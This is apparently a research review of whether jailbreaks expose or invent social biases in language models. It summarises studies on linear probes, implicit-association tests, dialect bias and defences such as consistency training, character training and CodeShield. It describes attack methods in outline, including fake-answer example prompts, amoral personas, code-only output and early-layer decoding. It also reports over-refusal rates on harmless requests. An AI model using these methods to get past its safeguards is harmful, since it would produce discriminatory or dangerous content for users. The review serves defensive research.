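| Base model | It also rates Brill lower | Its ratings have no relation to the innkeeper's |
| Other personas | A priest or a guard also rates Brill lower | The town that comes off worse changes with the persona |
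| Later decisions | With no attack, the model still trusts people from Brill less | With no attack, it treats the towns alike |

Both readings can be partly true of the same answer, since a persona might exaggerate a mild association already in the model. Under the uncovering reading, the association could come from safety training rather than the original training documents, as Deshpande and colleagues suspected of the pattern in their audit.

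### Predicting refused answers from a neutral sentence

Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, tested the predictions about neutral prompts and base models. They asked three small open chat models, Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 2 2B and Yi 6B, for numbers describing 222 countries, 939 occupations, 2,282 political leaders and 1,000 invented people. For example, they asked for the average IQ of an occupation and the percentage of its members who regularly lie at work. The models refused 63% of the questions on average, but the rate varied greatly. Gemma 2 9B refused to give an IQ for 80% of occupations, refused every question about lying, and answered every question about yearly income.

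The researchers used two jailbreaks to get the missing numbers. The first, which always worked, put five questions about made-up items before the real question, each with an answer chosen at random from a plausible range. The second, a roleplay prompt with an amoral persona, worked about 81% of the time.

Separately, they gave each model a neutral sentence stating that a document describes the occupation. The sentence didn't mention IQ or any other trait. They recorded the activation at its last token in every layer and fitted a linear probe, which predicts a number by giving each entry of the activation a weight. The method, called ridge regression, computes the weights as

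ŵ = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀy.

Each row of A is the activation for one occupation, y lists the jailbroken answers, and I is the identity matrix. The constant λ shrinks the weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its training examples. Suppose there were only two activations, each with a single entry, 1 and 2, and the answers were 2 and 4. With λ = 0, the weight is (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) / (1² + 2²) = 2. With λ = 5, it falls to 10 / (5 + 5) = 1.

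The researchers tested the probes on items left out of the training. For the larger Gemma, the predictions correlated with the jailbroken answers at around 0.7 for most traits and above 0.9 for some. A correlation of 0.7 means the probe accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. Correlations for the two smaller models were clearly lower, though many were still around 0.6. For the average IQ of a country, the correlation exceeded 0.8 in all three models.

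These results are hard to reconcile with the view that a model invents its numbers only to suit the jailbreak. If it did, its activations for a neutral sentence shouldn't predict them.

Base models don't refuse, so Shrivastava and Holtzman could ask them the same questions directly. They trained probes on the base models' activations and answers, then applied those probes to the chat models. The probes often predicted the jailbroken answers about as well as probes trained on the chat models themselves, which fits the superficial alignment hypothesis. They often failed to transfer for political leaders and invented people, but the probes trained on the chat models had mostly done poorly there too.

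Poor predictions for invented people also fit the view that the attack uncovers bias already in the model, because a model can't have learned anything about these people beyond what their names suggest. But predictions were also poor for real political leaders, so unfamiliarity can't fully explain the result.

### Rankings from 15,000 choices

Shrivastava and Holtzman also examined whether the associations affected comparisons. For each trait, they drew 15,000 random pairs of occupations and asked the model which of the two had more of it. The sample covered about 3% of the 440,391 possible pairs of the 939 occupations, and each occupation appeared about 32 times.

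The Bradley-Terry model turns an incomplete set of comparisons like this into a full ranking. It gives each item i a score s_i and assumes that

P(i chosen over j) = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + e^(s_j)).

The fitted scores are those that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose a language model calls the town of Arden more honest than Brill in three comparisons out of four, and Brill more honest than Corley in two out of three. The odds are 3 to 1 and 2 to 1, so Arden's score is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 above Brill's, and Brill's is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 above Corley's. Arden's score is then about 1.79 above Corley's, or odds of 6 to 1. The scores predict that the model would choose Arden over Corley 86% of the time, although it never compared the two.

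For the larger Gemma, the occupation rankings from these scores and from the probes had a correlation above 0.7 for two traits, IQ and the percentage of women. Correlations for countries were higher on average.

This is weaker evidence about later decisions than it appears. Chat models typically refuse such comparisons, so the researchers again used the jailbreak with examples. (The persona prompt produced no comparisons.) They were therefore matching probes trained on one set of jailbroken answers against another set of jailbroken answers. They suggest that a model might steer a user in a supposedly low-IQ occupation towards an easier course of study, but they didn't test any such decision. The percentage of women in an occupation is also a poor example of a prejudice that models refuse to express, because it is an ordinary statistic and the larger Gemma refused only 10% of requests for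 it.

### A learned association or the materials for one

Shrivastava and Holtzman conclude that jailbreaks bring out beliefs the models already had. One difficulty is that the probes generally predicted the amoral persona's answers less well than the answers that followed plain examples. Lowering every IQ by ten points would not have changed the correlation, so the persona must have changed the order of the items or made the answers more erratic. This suggests that some of the content came from the persona itself. The persona prompt also failed more often, so some probes were trained on fewer answers. On the smaller Gemma, for example, it produced an IQ for only 18% of the occupations the model had refused to rate.

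Probes trained on activations from the jailbreak prompts usually did better than those trained on the neutral sentence. With the example prompt, the correlation rose by more than 0.1 in nearly every case. Some improvement is to be expected, because the trait appears in the jailbreak prompt but not in the neutral sentence. But Shrivastava and Holtzman acknowledge that the models may also have been making up part of the answer in response to the particular jailbreak.

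A probe can also succeed when the model has never linked the group with the trait. The activation for "surgeon" probably contains information about education and pay. If a jailbroken model guesses a surgeon's IQ from years of schooling, a probe can predict the guess from the same information. In the running example, the model might have learned nothing about Brill except that it is a port, and the innkeeper might reason that ports attract swindlers. A probe could then predict his low rating of Brill from a neutral sentence. The model would have learned the separate ideas in training but combined them into a prejudice only when prompted for a judgment.

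Shrivastava and Holtzman report only correlations, which don't show whether the model uses what the probe detects. A researcher could test this by changing the activation along the probe's direction and checking whether the model's decisions change, as Arditi and colleagues did with the refusal direction. Shrivastava and Holtzman also report the best layer for each trait, which makes the correlations somewhat too high, but with hundreds of occupations, picking the best layer is unlikely to produce a correlation of 0.7 on its own.

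Many of the questions have no reliable answer, as the researchers point out, so nobody can check the models' numbers against the truth. A successful probe predicts a model's answers whether the model is repeating a common stereotype or guessing consistently.

### Refused content in earlier layers

Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Who's asking?*, looked for refused content in the earlier layers of the chat version of Llama 2 13B. They rewrote AdvBench requests to sound less openly harmful and tested the model on 100 of them. It normally answered 39%. The team then took the activation from an earlier layer and sent it directly to the end of the model to choose the first token of the answer. The rate rose to 55%, counting a request as answered if the method worked from any layer after the 13th. They conclude that safety training adds safeguards in particular layers and leaves harmful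 content in the earlier ones.

The increase may largely reflect the number of attempts. The team tried every other layer, so each request had 13 chances instead of the normal model's one. The best single layer produced a rate of 40%, almost the same as the normal model's. Only the first token came from the earlier layer, and the whole model then continued as usual, so the method may have worked by starting the answer with something other than an apology. Qi and colleagues found that supplying an opening can have this effect.

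The team also changed how the model represented the user. When they subtracted a direction associated with selfish users, the response rate rose from 39% to 52%, and the model attributed more innocent motives to the user. An intervention like this can change how the model interprets a request as well as whether it refuses.

Even if the earlier layers contain refused content, that is only indirect evidence about prejudice. The requests tested whether the model would produce harmful text, and they covered crime and misinformation as well as hate speech. A model that can write an insult about people from Brill doesn't necessarily associate them with dishonesty.

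### Word associations without a jailbreak

A test that needs no jailbreak avoids the question of whether the jailbreak added the bias. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, based such a test on the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair groups with good or bad words. They began with GPT-4, which did well on standard bias tests. For example, when a question gave too little information to choose between two people, GPT-4 correctly declined to choose 98% of the time.

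In the new test, the model receives a shuffled list of words and has to write one of two group names or labels after each. The bias score is

N(a, X) / [N(a, X) + N(a, Y)] + N(b, Y) / [N(b, X) + N(b, Y)] − 1,

where a and b are the groups, X and Y are the kinds of word stereotypically linked with each, and N counts the pairings. Suppose the list has eight honest words and eight dishonest ones. If the model gives Arden six honest and two dishonest words and gives Brill the rest, the score is 6/8 + 6/8 − 1 = 0.5. An even split scores 0, and a complete separation scores 1.

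The team tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Llama family on 21 stereotypes and found significant bias on 19 of them. None of the models refused. In one answer, GPT-4 put "white" after all eight positive words and "black" after all eight negative ones. All eight models linked science more with men than with women. The larger models tended to have higher bias scores.

The test still forces models to assign every word to a group, but that doesn't explain why their choices matched familiar stereotypes. A model might also recognise a well-known psychological test and reproduce the usual result. Bai and colleagues tried to guard against such effects by varying the instructions and having a language model generate new word lists.

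Their second test measured bias in the models' decisions. GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggested who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It tended to choose Julia for weddings and Ben for management. The eight models again showed significant bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though the biases were smaller and the models refused about 20% of the time. GPT-4 was less biased when it judged one person at a time. It approved of a female student studying science 91% of the time, and of her studying the humanities every time.

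In GPT-4, each one-point increase in the word score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. This appears to confirm the uncovering reading's prediction about later decisions, but the model did both tasks in the same prompt, so it may have made some decisions to match the word list it had just written. Nikeghbal and colleagues' staged conversations suggest that models tend to be consistent in this way. The separate decision tests avoid this problem and still showed bias.

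In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word test on newer models with 15 of the stereotypes. They compared models that answered immediately with models that wrote out their reasoning first. The table gives the average bias scores.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.413 | 0.130 |
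| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The bias therefore still appeared in models released in 2025. Reasoning greatly reduced it for Claude and apparently for OpenAI's models, though the OpenAI comparison is between two separate models. Reasoning made no significant difference for Gemini or Llama.

Apsel and Jones also tested words such as "cause", which is neutral but usually appears near bad things like damage or illness. Reasoning did not similarly reduce these associations, so it doesn't seem to weaken associations in general. More likely, some models recognise a social stereotype while reasoning and correct for it, in which case the association is still there when they answer without reasoning first. Reasoning reduced the bias most for the stereotype linking race with guilt, which is widely known to be harmful, and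 least for the one about light and dark skin, whose words have many innocent uses.

*Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) found the same contrast for transgender people. Models showed no bias when the researchers asked them openly, but in most cases they paired negative words with "transgender" and positive words with "cisgender", whatever the language of the test.

A biased decision could also come from something other than training or a jailbreak. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, report that models can form new biases as they explore a task. Discrimination during a long task is therefore weaker evidence that a jailbreak uncovered an existing bias than discrimination in a single answer given at the start.

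### Judging speakers by their dialect

The word test names the groups, or uses names that suggest them. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, left race out of their test. They gave 12 versions of five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, short texts in African American English or Standard American English. In one version of the test, the texts came in pairs with the same meaning. They then compared, for the two dialects, the probability P(x | v(t)) that a model assigned to adjectives describing the writer, where t is the text, v is the prompt around it and x is an adjective such as "lazy".

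When the team asked about African Americans by name, the adjectives that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated with them most strongly were all positive, but the strongest adjectives were all negative when the models were given only text in African American English. The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs and judged them to have lower IQs. In imaginary trials where the text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used Standard American English. When the defendants were already guilty of murder, the models sentenced 27.7% and 22.8% to death, respectively.

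A general bias against nonstandard writing doesn't adequately explain the results, because the team also tested other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and texts with random errors. The trials forced the models to give verdicts on evidence that couldn't justify any. As with the word test, this can explain why the models gave verdicts, but not why the verdicts depended on the dialect.

Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, its successor trained with human feedback. The table shows how favourable the models' strongest associations were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

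| What the prompt contained | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| African Americans by name | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Only the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Only the improvement in the associations with the named group was statistically significant. This is good evidence, obtained without a jailbreak, that an association can remain after training that changes a model's explicit statements. But it comes from a single pair of OpenAI models, which may differ in more than human feedback.

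Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, argue that this kind of training can even increase implicit bias by making models less aware of race. If so, a chat model could have a stronger association than its base model, and comparing the two would show less clearly whether an attack uncovered a bias or invented it.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, repeated the dialect test on Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4. The models rated 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness, and gave worse ratings to the tweets in African American English. The gap was wider when a prompt included both tweets of a pair. This matches Bai and colleagues' finding about relative decisions, but a side-by-side prompt also makes dialect the only obvious difference between two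 messages that mean the same thing. The prompt may create some of the bias it is used to measure, much as a race field in a function makes a model more likely to use race.

Kondapally and colleagues found that naming the dialect in the prompt increased the bias further, and they present this as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' result. The two experiments are not quite comparable, because Hofmann and colleagues asked openly about African Americans as people, while Kondapally and colleagues named the dialect and asked the models to rate a tweet. Safety training may have taught models to describe the group favorably without removing their bias against the way some of its members write.

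### Where these tests agree with the attacks

*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the study by Bai, Wang and colleagues, contrasts its test with jailbreaks. It treats jailbreaks as a way to rediscover the open bias that training had suppressed, and its own test as a way to measure bias that existing tests had missed. If both kinds of bias come from the same learned associations, the two methods should often find bias involving the same groups and traits.

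The biases that roleplay and code prompts bring out sometimes match those found in other tests. The function that ChatGPT wrote in 2022 treated men as good scientists, and all eight models in the word test linked science with men. GPT-3.5 did worse on exams when Gupta and colleagues told it to answer as a physically disabled person, and disability was also among the stronger health-related biases that Bai and colleagues found. Neither the code prompt nor the roleplay prompt specified which group to treat as less capable, so a learned association is the more likely source of that choice.

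The methods give different results for race. Bai and colleagues found larger biases for race than for gender, health or religion. But Deshpande and colleagues' personas were less toxic about Africans than about Northern Europeans, and Nikeghbal and colleagues' staged conversations elicited prejudices about race less readily than those about national origin. If an attack only removed the refusal and exposed the learned associations, race should have been among the easiest subjects on which to elicit bias.

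Hofmann and colleagues' results fit Deshpande and colleagues' suggestion that training still protects some groups when a model adopts a persona. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 described African Americans positively when the prompt named them, but not when the only cue was African American English. The persona and staged-conversation jailbreaks named the groups, so a test that never mentions race could detect associations that these jailbreaks miss.

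## Trials of defences against persona and code prompts

Testing a defence can also test an explanation of why a jailbreak works. If mismatched generalisation is the cause, safety training on roleplay should make persona attacks fail, and safe examples in code should help more than further refusals in prose. Most of these trials used small open models, so they are better evidence about causes than about how well current commercial models are protected.

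### Training a model to disregard the persona

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Intent from Role*, developed a training method for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B based on the principle that a persona may change a model's style but should not change whether it gives a harmful answer. They used an automated search to find personas that got the models to comply with harmful requests, kept 100 varied ones, and then combined three kinds of training.

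The first was preference training on 20,000 pairs of a safe and a harmful answer to the same request, half of them with a persona in the prompt. It minimises

−log σ(s(safe) − s(harmful)), where s(y) = β log [P_new(y) / P_old(y)].

Here σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the safe answer gains probability relative to the harmful one.

The second was training on 15,000 examples of good answers to mostly ordinary requests. The team had a third of these answers rewritten in the voices of random personas, so that the model wouldn't treat every persona as a sign of harm.

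The third was a consistency term, which compares the model's probabilities for a harmful request with and without the persona:

Σ_y P(y | request) log [P(y | request) / P(y | persona, request)].

Suppose the model declines to compare Arden and Brill 90% of the time in its own voice but only 30% of the time as the innkeeper. If these are the only two outcomes, the term is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.7) ≈ 0.79. It falls to zero when the innkeeper also declines 90% of the time. The method holds the probabilities for the model's own voice fixed, so the model can't lower the term by becoming less careful about direct questions.

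The team tested the models with personas that weren't used in training. These personas were based on personality types and developed with help from another model. For each model, the table gives the average attack success rate over seven collections of harmful requests and the share of harmless requests refused, both as percentages.

| Training | Qwen: attack success | Qwen: harmless requests refused | Llama: attack success | Llama: harmless requests refused |
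|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 60.1 | 5.4 | 30.2 | 12.8 |
| Without the consistency term | 9.9 | 11.4 | 7.2 | 18.5 |
| Full method | 5.4 | 9.1 | 5.2 | 17.9 |

About 92% of the reduction in each model came without the consistency term, which Li and colleagues call essential. Ordinary training on safe answers, half of it with personas in the prompt, produced most of the reduction. Mismatched generalisation predicts this result. Competing objectives could also explain it, since the same examples teach a model which instruction to follow when staying in character conflicts with refusing.

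The training barely affected harmless roleplay. On CharacterEval, a test of role-playing ability, Qwen's average score for consistency with its character fell from 2.83 to 2.82, and Llama's fell from 2.69 to 2.63. In one example, Qwen refused a request for a bomb tutorial while keeping some of the manner of the streetwise trickster it was playing. The CharacterEval scores cover role-playing in general, so they don't show whether the training made the models worse at playing villains.

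The protection carried over only partly to other jailbreaks. On a collection of prompts that users had shared online, attack success fell from 32.9% to 14.0% for Qwen and from 13.3% to 3.2% for Llama. On a set of 2,000 more elaborate adversarial prompts, Qwen still gave harmful answers 24.2% of the time, down from 45.8%. Li and colleagues didn't specifically test code-format prompts.

A second method comes closer to isolating the cause, because it supplies no new examples of safe answers. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, start with two copies of one model. The teacher copy never changes and sees only the bare harmful request. The student sees the same request inside a jailbreak, such as a roleplay or an invented film project, and writes an answer. For each token of that answer, the method calculates

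δ_t = log P_student(y_t | wrapped request) − log P_teacher(y_t | bare request),

where both probabilities also depend on the earlier tokens of the answer. Training then reduces these differences. If the student, as the innkeeper, gives the word "Brill" a probability of 0.5 where the teacher gives it 0.01, the difference is ln 50 ≈ 3.9, and training makes the student less likely to write the word.

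Han and colleagues trained three models on 100 harmful requests and tested them on 100 others. Attack success fell from 32%, 38% and 36% to 0%, 0% and 1%. The models could evidently already refuse these requests, but their earlier training hadn't taught them to do so when the requests were disguised. The result is weaker evidence of transfer, because the training and test jailbreaks came in the same format.

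Han and colleagues therefore also trained a separate attacking model against each defended model. The attackers succeeded about 97% of the time on the original models and close to 0% on the defended ones, though they had a fixed number of training steps and a more persistent attacker might do better. It is hard to tell how much the method improves on an older one, which trains on a fixed set of the teacher's answers, because they report the attacker's success against the older method as about 5% in their results and 87% in their introduction.

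Training a model to answer a wrapped request exactly like the bare one can make it less useful for fiction. In one of the team's examples of success, the model declines to write a film scene in which a scammer deceives a victim. A model trained this way might also refuse a novelist who wants a bigoted innkeeper. The team checked for lost ability in science questions, mathematics and following instructions, but not in creative writing.

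### Training a safe character

A developer can also train a persona into a model instead of teaching it to disregard personas. In *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) had a large model, Qwen3-Max, describe a fictional person who is honest, kind, polite and competent at almost everything. Qwen3-Max then answered about 600 questions from personality and values questionnaires as that person. It also rewrote the questions as everyday situations, so that a question about making friends easily became one about a gathering in a new neighbourhood. The team added 240 harmful requests with refusals in the character's voice, and trained six small models on the whole set. The training examples never included the description of the character, so the models had to learn the character from the answers.

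For comparison, the team trained the same models on an equal amount of ordinary conversation and refusals of the same 240 requests, written without a character. The table gives the average attack success in percent. The first pair of columns covers five tests, some with jailbreaks and some without. For the second pair, the researchers made harmful requests directly and began the model's answer with a phrase of agreement.

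| Model | Ordinary refusals | Safe character | Ordinary refusals, answer begun | Safe character, answer begun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.1 | 14.4 | 41.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 7.7 | 1.8 | 65.1 | 23.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.3 | 8.7 | 42.6 | 16.5 |
| LRC-4B | 22.2 | 18.8 | 12.7 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B Instruct | 20.6 | 21.9 | 17.2 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3-4B Instruct | 0.9 | 3.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 |

The models in the first four rows hadn't had the usual assistant training, though LRC-4B had inherited some of its effects from the model it was distilled from. Character training helped these models most, especially when the answer had already begun badly. This fits the thin-layer account, in which ordinary refusal training mostly affects the opening words of an answer. In the two models that were already assistants, character training did slightly worse than ordinary refusal training on the standard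 tests.

It is less clear that the result supports the persona account. If a stable character protected the models, those that acquired the most stable character should have gained the most. The team measured stability by how concentrated a model's answers were on a new personality questionnaire. Qwen2.5-3B became much more consistent but was no safer on the standard tests than with ordinary refusals, while Gemma became much safer although its consistency barely changed. The character's refusals also gave moral reasons, while the ordinary ones were more generic, and this difference could also explain the gains. Training a character with no particular morals on the same questionnaires would help separate these explanations.

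DAN-style prompts still worked on some models after character training. On LRC-4B, they succeeded 48.4% of the time, compared with 59.7% after ordinary refusal training and 70.3% before either kind of training. Llama fully answered 54.0% of harmless questions that merely sound dangerous after character training, compared with 30.0% after ordinary refusal training.

### A safe persona in the prompt

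Putting the character in the prompt requires no training, but it was less effective. When Pang and colleagues gave LRC-4B the description of their safe character as standing instructions, average attack success fell only from 37.2% to 33.0%, compared with 18.8% when they trained the character in.

The "Safety Monitor" persona from *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* did better on JailbreakBench, raising the refusal rate from 53.2% to 70.9%. The lower figure matches the result for Qwen2.5-7B with its default instructions removed. With those instructions, the model's refusal rate was 55.7%, so the gain over normal use is about 15 points rather than 18. The shortest version of the persona added only 8.9 points.

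The same study found that personas describing subject experts made Qwen2.5-7B less accurate. Its score on MMLU, a large multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with the shortest descriptions and to 66.3% with long ones. These personas were experts in fields such as mathematics and writing, so the results don't directly measure how the Safety Monitor affects accuracy. The study's remedy was a small trained component that activates persona-like behaviour only when it is likely to help. This kept MMLU accuracy at 71.7% and raised JailbreakBench refusals to 62.0%, but on Llama 3.1 8B it left refusals at 19.0%.

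Two models trained to imitate the reasoning of a larger one refused almost nothing, with or without a safety persona. The study attributes this to the later training, which lacked safety examples and erased the refusals the original models had learned. This suggests that a safety persona can strengthen a tendency to refuse but can't create one. Prompts also failed to remove the exam biases that Gupta and colleagues found.

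### Safety examples in code

For code, the most direct test uses a setting where the model can't write a refusal. Software that uses a model to write programs can restrict the model's output to valid code, which prevents syntax errors but also rules out a sentence of apology. Zhang, Lu and Li (2026) show in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* that this restriction makes models much more likely to write malicious programs, and they propose a defence called CodeShield.

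A simplified example shows why more refusal training may not help. Suppose a model asked to score the honesty of the two towns has a 0.90 probability of declining, a 0.08 probability of writing a function that ranks them, and a 0.02 probability of writing one that treats them equally. If only code is allowed, the probabilities of the two functions are rescaled to add up to 1, and the ranking function gets 0.08/0.10, or 80%. Further training might raise the probability of declining to 0.98 and shrink the other two in proportion, to 0.016 and 0.004. The ranking function would still get 80% if only code were allowed.

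CodeShield teaches the missing preference for harmless code over malicious code. For each of 2,000 malicious requests, the team ranked a refusal in prose above harmless code, and harmless code above malicious code. The harmless code was five unrelated snippets drawn at random from a large collection. The variety matters because an attacker could rule out a single stock response, such as an empty program, by changing the format rules.

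The next table shows average attack success on two sets of malicious coding requests to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, in percent.

| Training | Any output allowed | Only code allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 28.4 | 83.1 |
| Refusals in prose | 5.4 | 77.4 |
| CodeShield | 2.1 | 5.6 |

Prose refusals alone removed most of the danger when the model could answer freely, but almost none when its output was restricted. This is some of the best evidence for mismatched generalisation in code, because both methods used the same malicious requests and differed only in that CodeShield added safe answers in code. CodeShield's protection also carried over to free answers, where it did slightly better than prose refusals alone.

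An ordinary code-format prompt is a less extreme case, since the model can still decline in words. The restricted output was in Python, so these figures don't show that the protection would extend to formats such as JSON. Zhang and colleagues report only minor losses on ordinary programming tests. But if the model mistook an innocent request for a malicious one, the user would receive an irrelevant program with no explanation. For the two towns, a function that returned equal scores or an error message would be safe and more useful.

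### Screening prompts and answers

Classifiers are separate programs that check a chatbot's prompts, its answers or both, and block whatever they label harmful, without changing how the chatbot's model responds. Developers can update them when a new attack appears without retraining the main model. Classifiers also aren't asked to play a character in the user's story. Those that check answers can detect a function that demeans people even when the prompt looked harmless.

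These advantages depend on the operator keeping the classifier in place. Someone who downloads an open model can leave it out, which is why Zhang and colleagues concentrate on training. They also point out that screening adds delay. Gao showed that a classifier can also be attacked.

Li and colleagues compared their own training with a simple form of screening, in which a language model checks answers for harm. Screening reduced the success rate of unseen personas from 60.1% to 21.7% on Qwen and from 30.2% to 8.0% on Llama. Their training did better on both models, but the screening used a general model rather than a classifier built for the purpose.

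The rate of false alarms matters as much as the share of attacks blocked, because most users aren't attacking anything. Suppose a classifier blocks 95% of harmful conversations and 0.5% of harmless ones. In a million conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful, it blocks 950 harmful ones and 4,995 harmless ones, so about 84% of the conversations it blocks are harmless. A developer can loosen the threshold to block fewer harmless conversations, but the classifier will then miss more attacks.

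Screening and training can also be combined. If training lets through 5% of attacks and a classifier misses 10% of harmful answers, only 0.5% of attacks would get past both, provided their errors were independent. The errors may not be independent, because bland variable names in a function could keep the model from refusing and also keep the classifier from flagging the answer.

### Whether defences change what the model has learned

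The trials of training and safety personas measured refusals and harmful answers. They didn't test whether a model still associated a group with a trait, and some of the methods work in ways that give little reason to expect that association to change. Han and colleagues' training makes a model answer the wrapped request as it already answered the bare one. If the bare answer was a refusal that concealed a prejudice about Brill, the innkeeper's answer will now conceal it too. Han and colleagues say their method adds no new knowledge. Pang and colleagues' training is broader and includes questions about social values, but they didn't measure stereotypes before and after it.

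Hofmann and colleagues' dialect tests and Shrivastava and Holtzman's probes suggest that associations can survive other kinds of training. Neither result concerns a defence designed to remove bias, which might work better.

Attack success is a poor measure of such a defence. Suppose that, before training, the innkeeper compares a real group with an invented town in all of 200 runs and rates the real group lower in 140. After training, he declines in 190 runs and rates the real group lower in 7 of the other 10. The attack's success rate has fallen from 100% to 5%, but he still rates the real group lower in 70% of the comparisons he makes. Ten comparisons are too few to be sure that his preference is unchanged, and at this rate it would take about 4,000 runs to collect 200.

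A fuller trial would compare the model before and after debiasing. It would repeat the word-association and dialect tests, fit new probes to neutral sentences about the group, and try personas and code prompts that the training hadn't included, with invented groups as controls. If the new attacks still brought out the same preference, the training would have changed mainly when the model expresses it. If the preference no longer appeared under the attacks or in the dialect test but a probe could still predict the old ratings, the model might retain the information without using it in its judgments. A failed probe alone wouldn't show that the information was gone, because a model can store information in a form that a linear probe can't detect.
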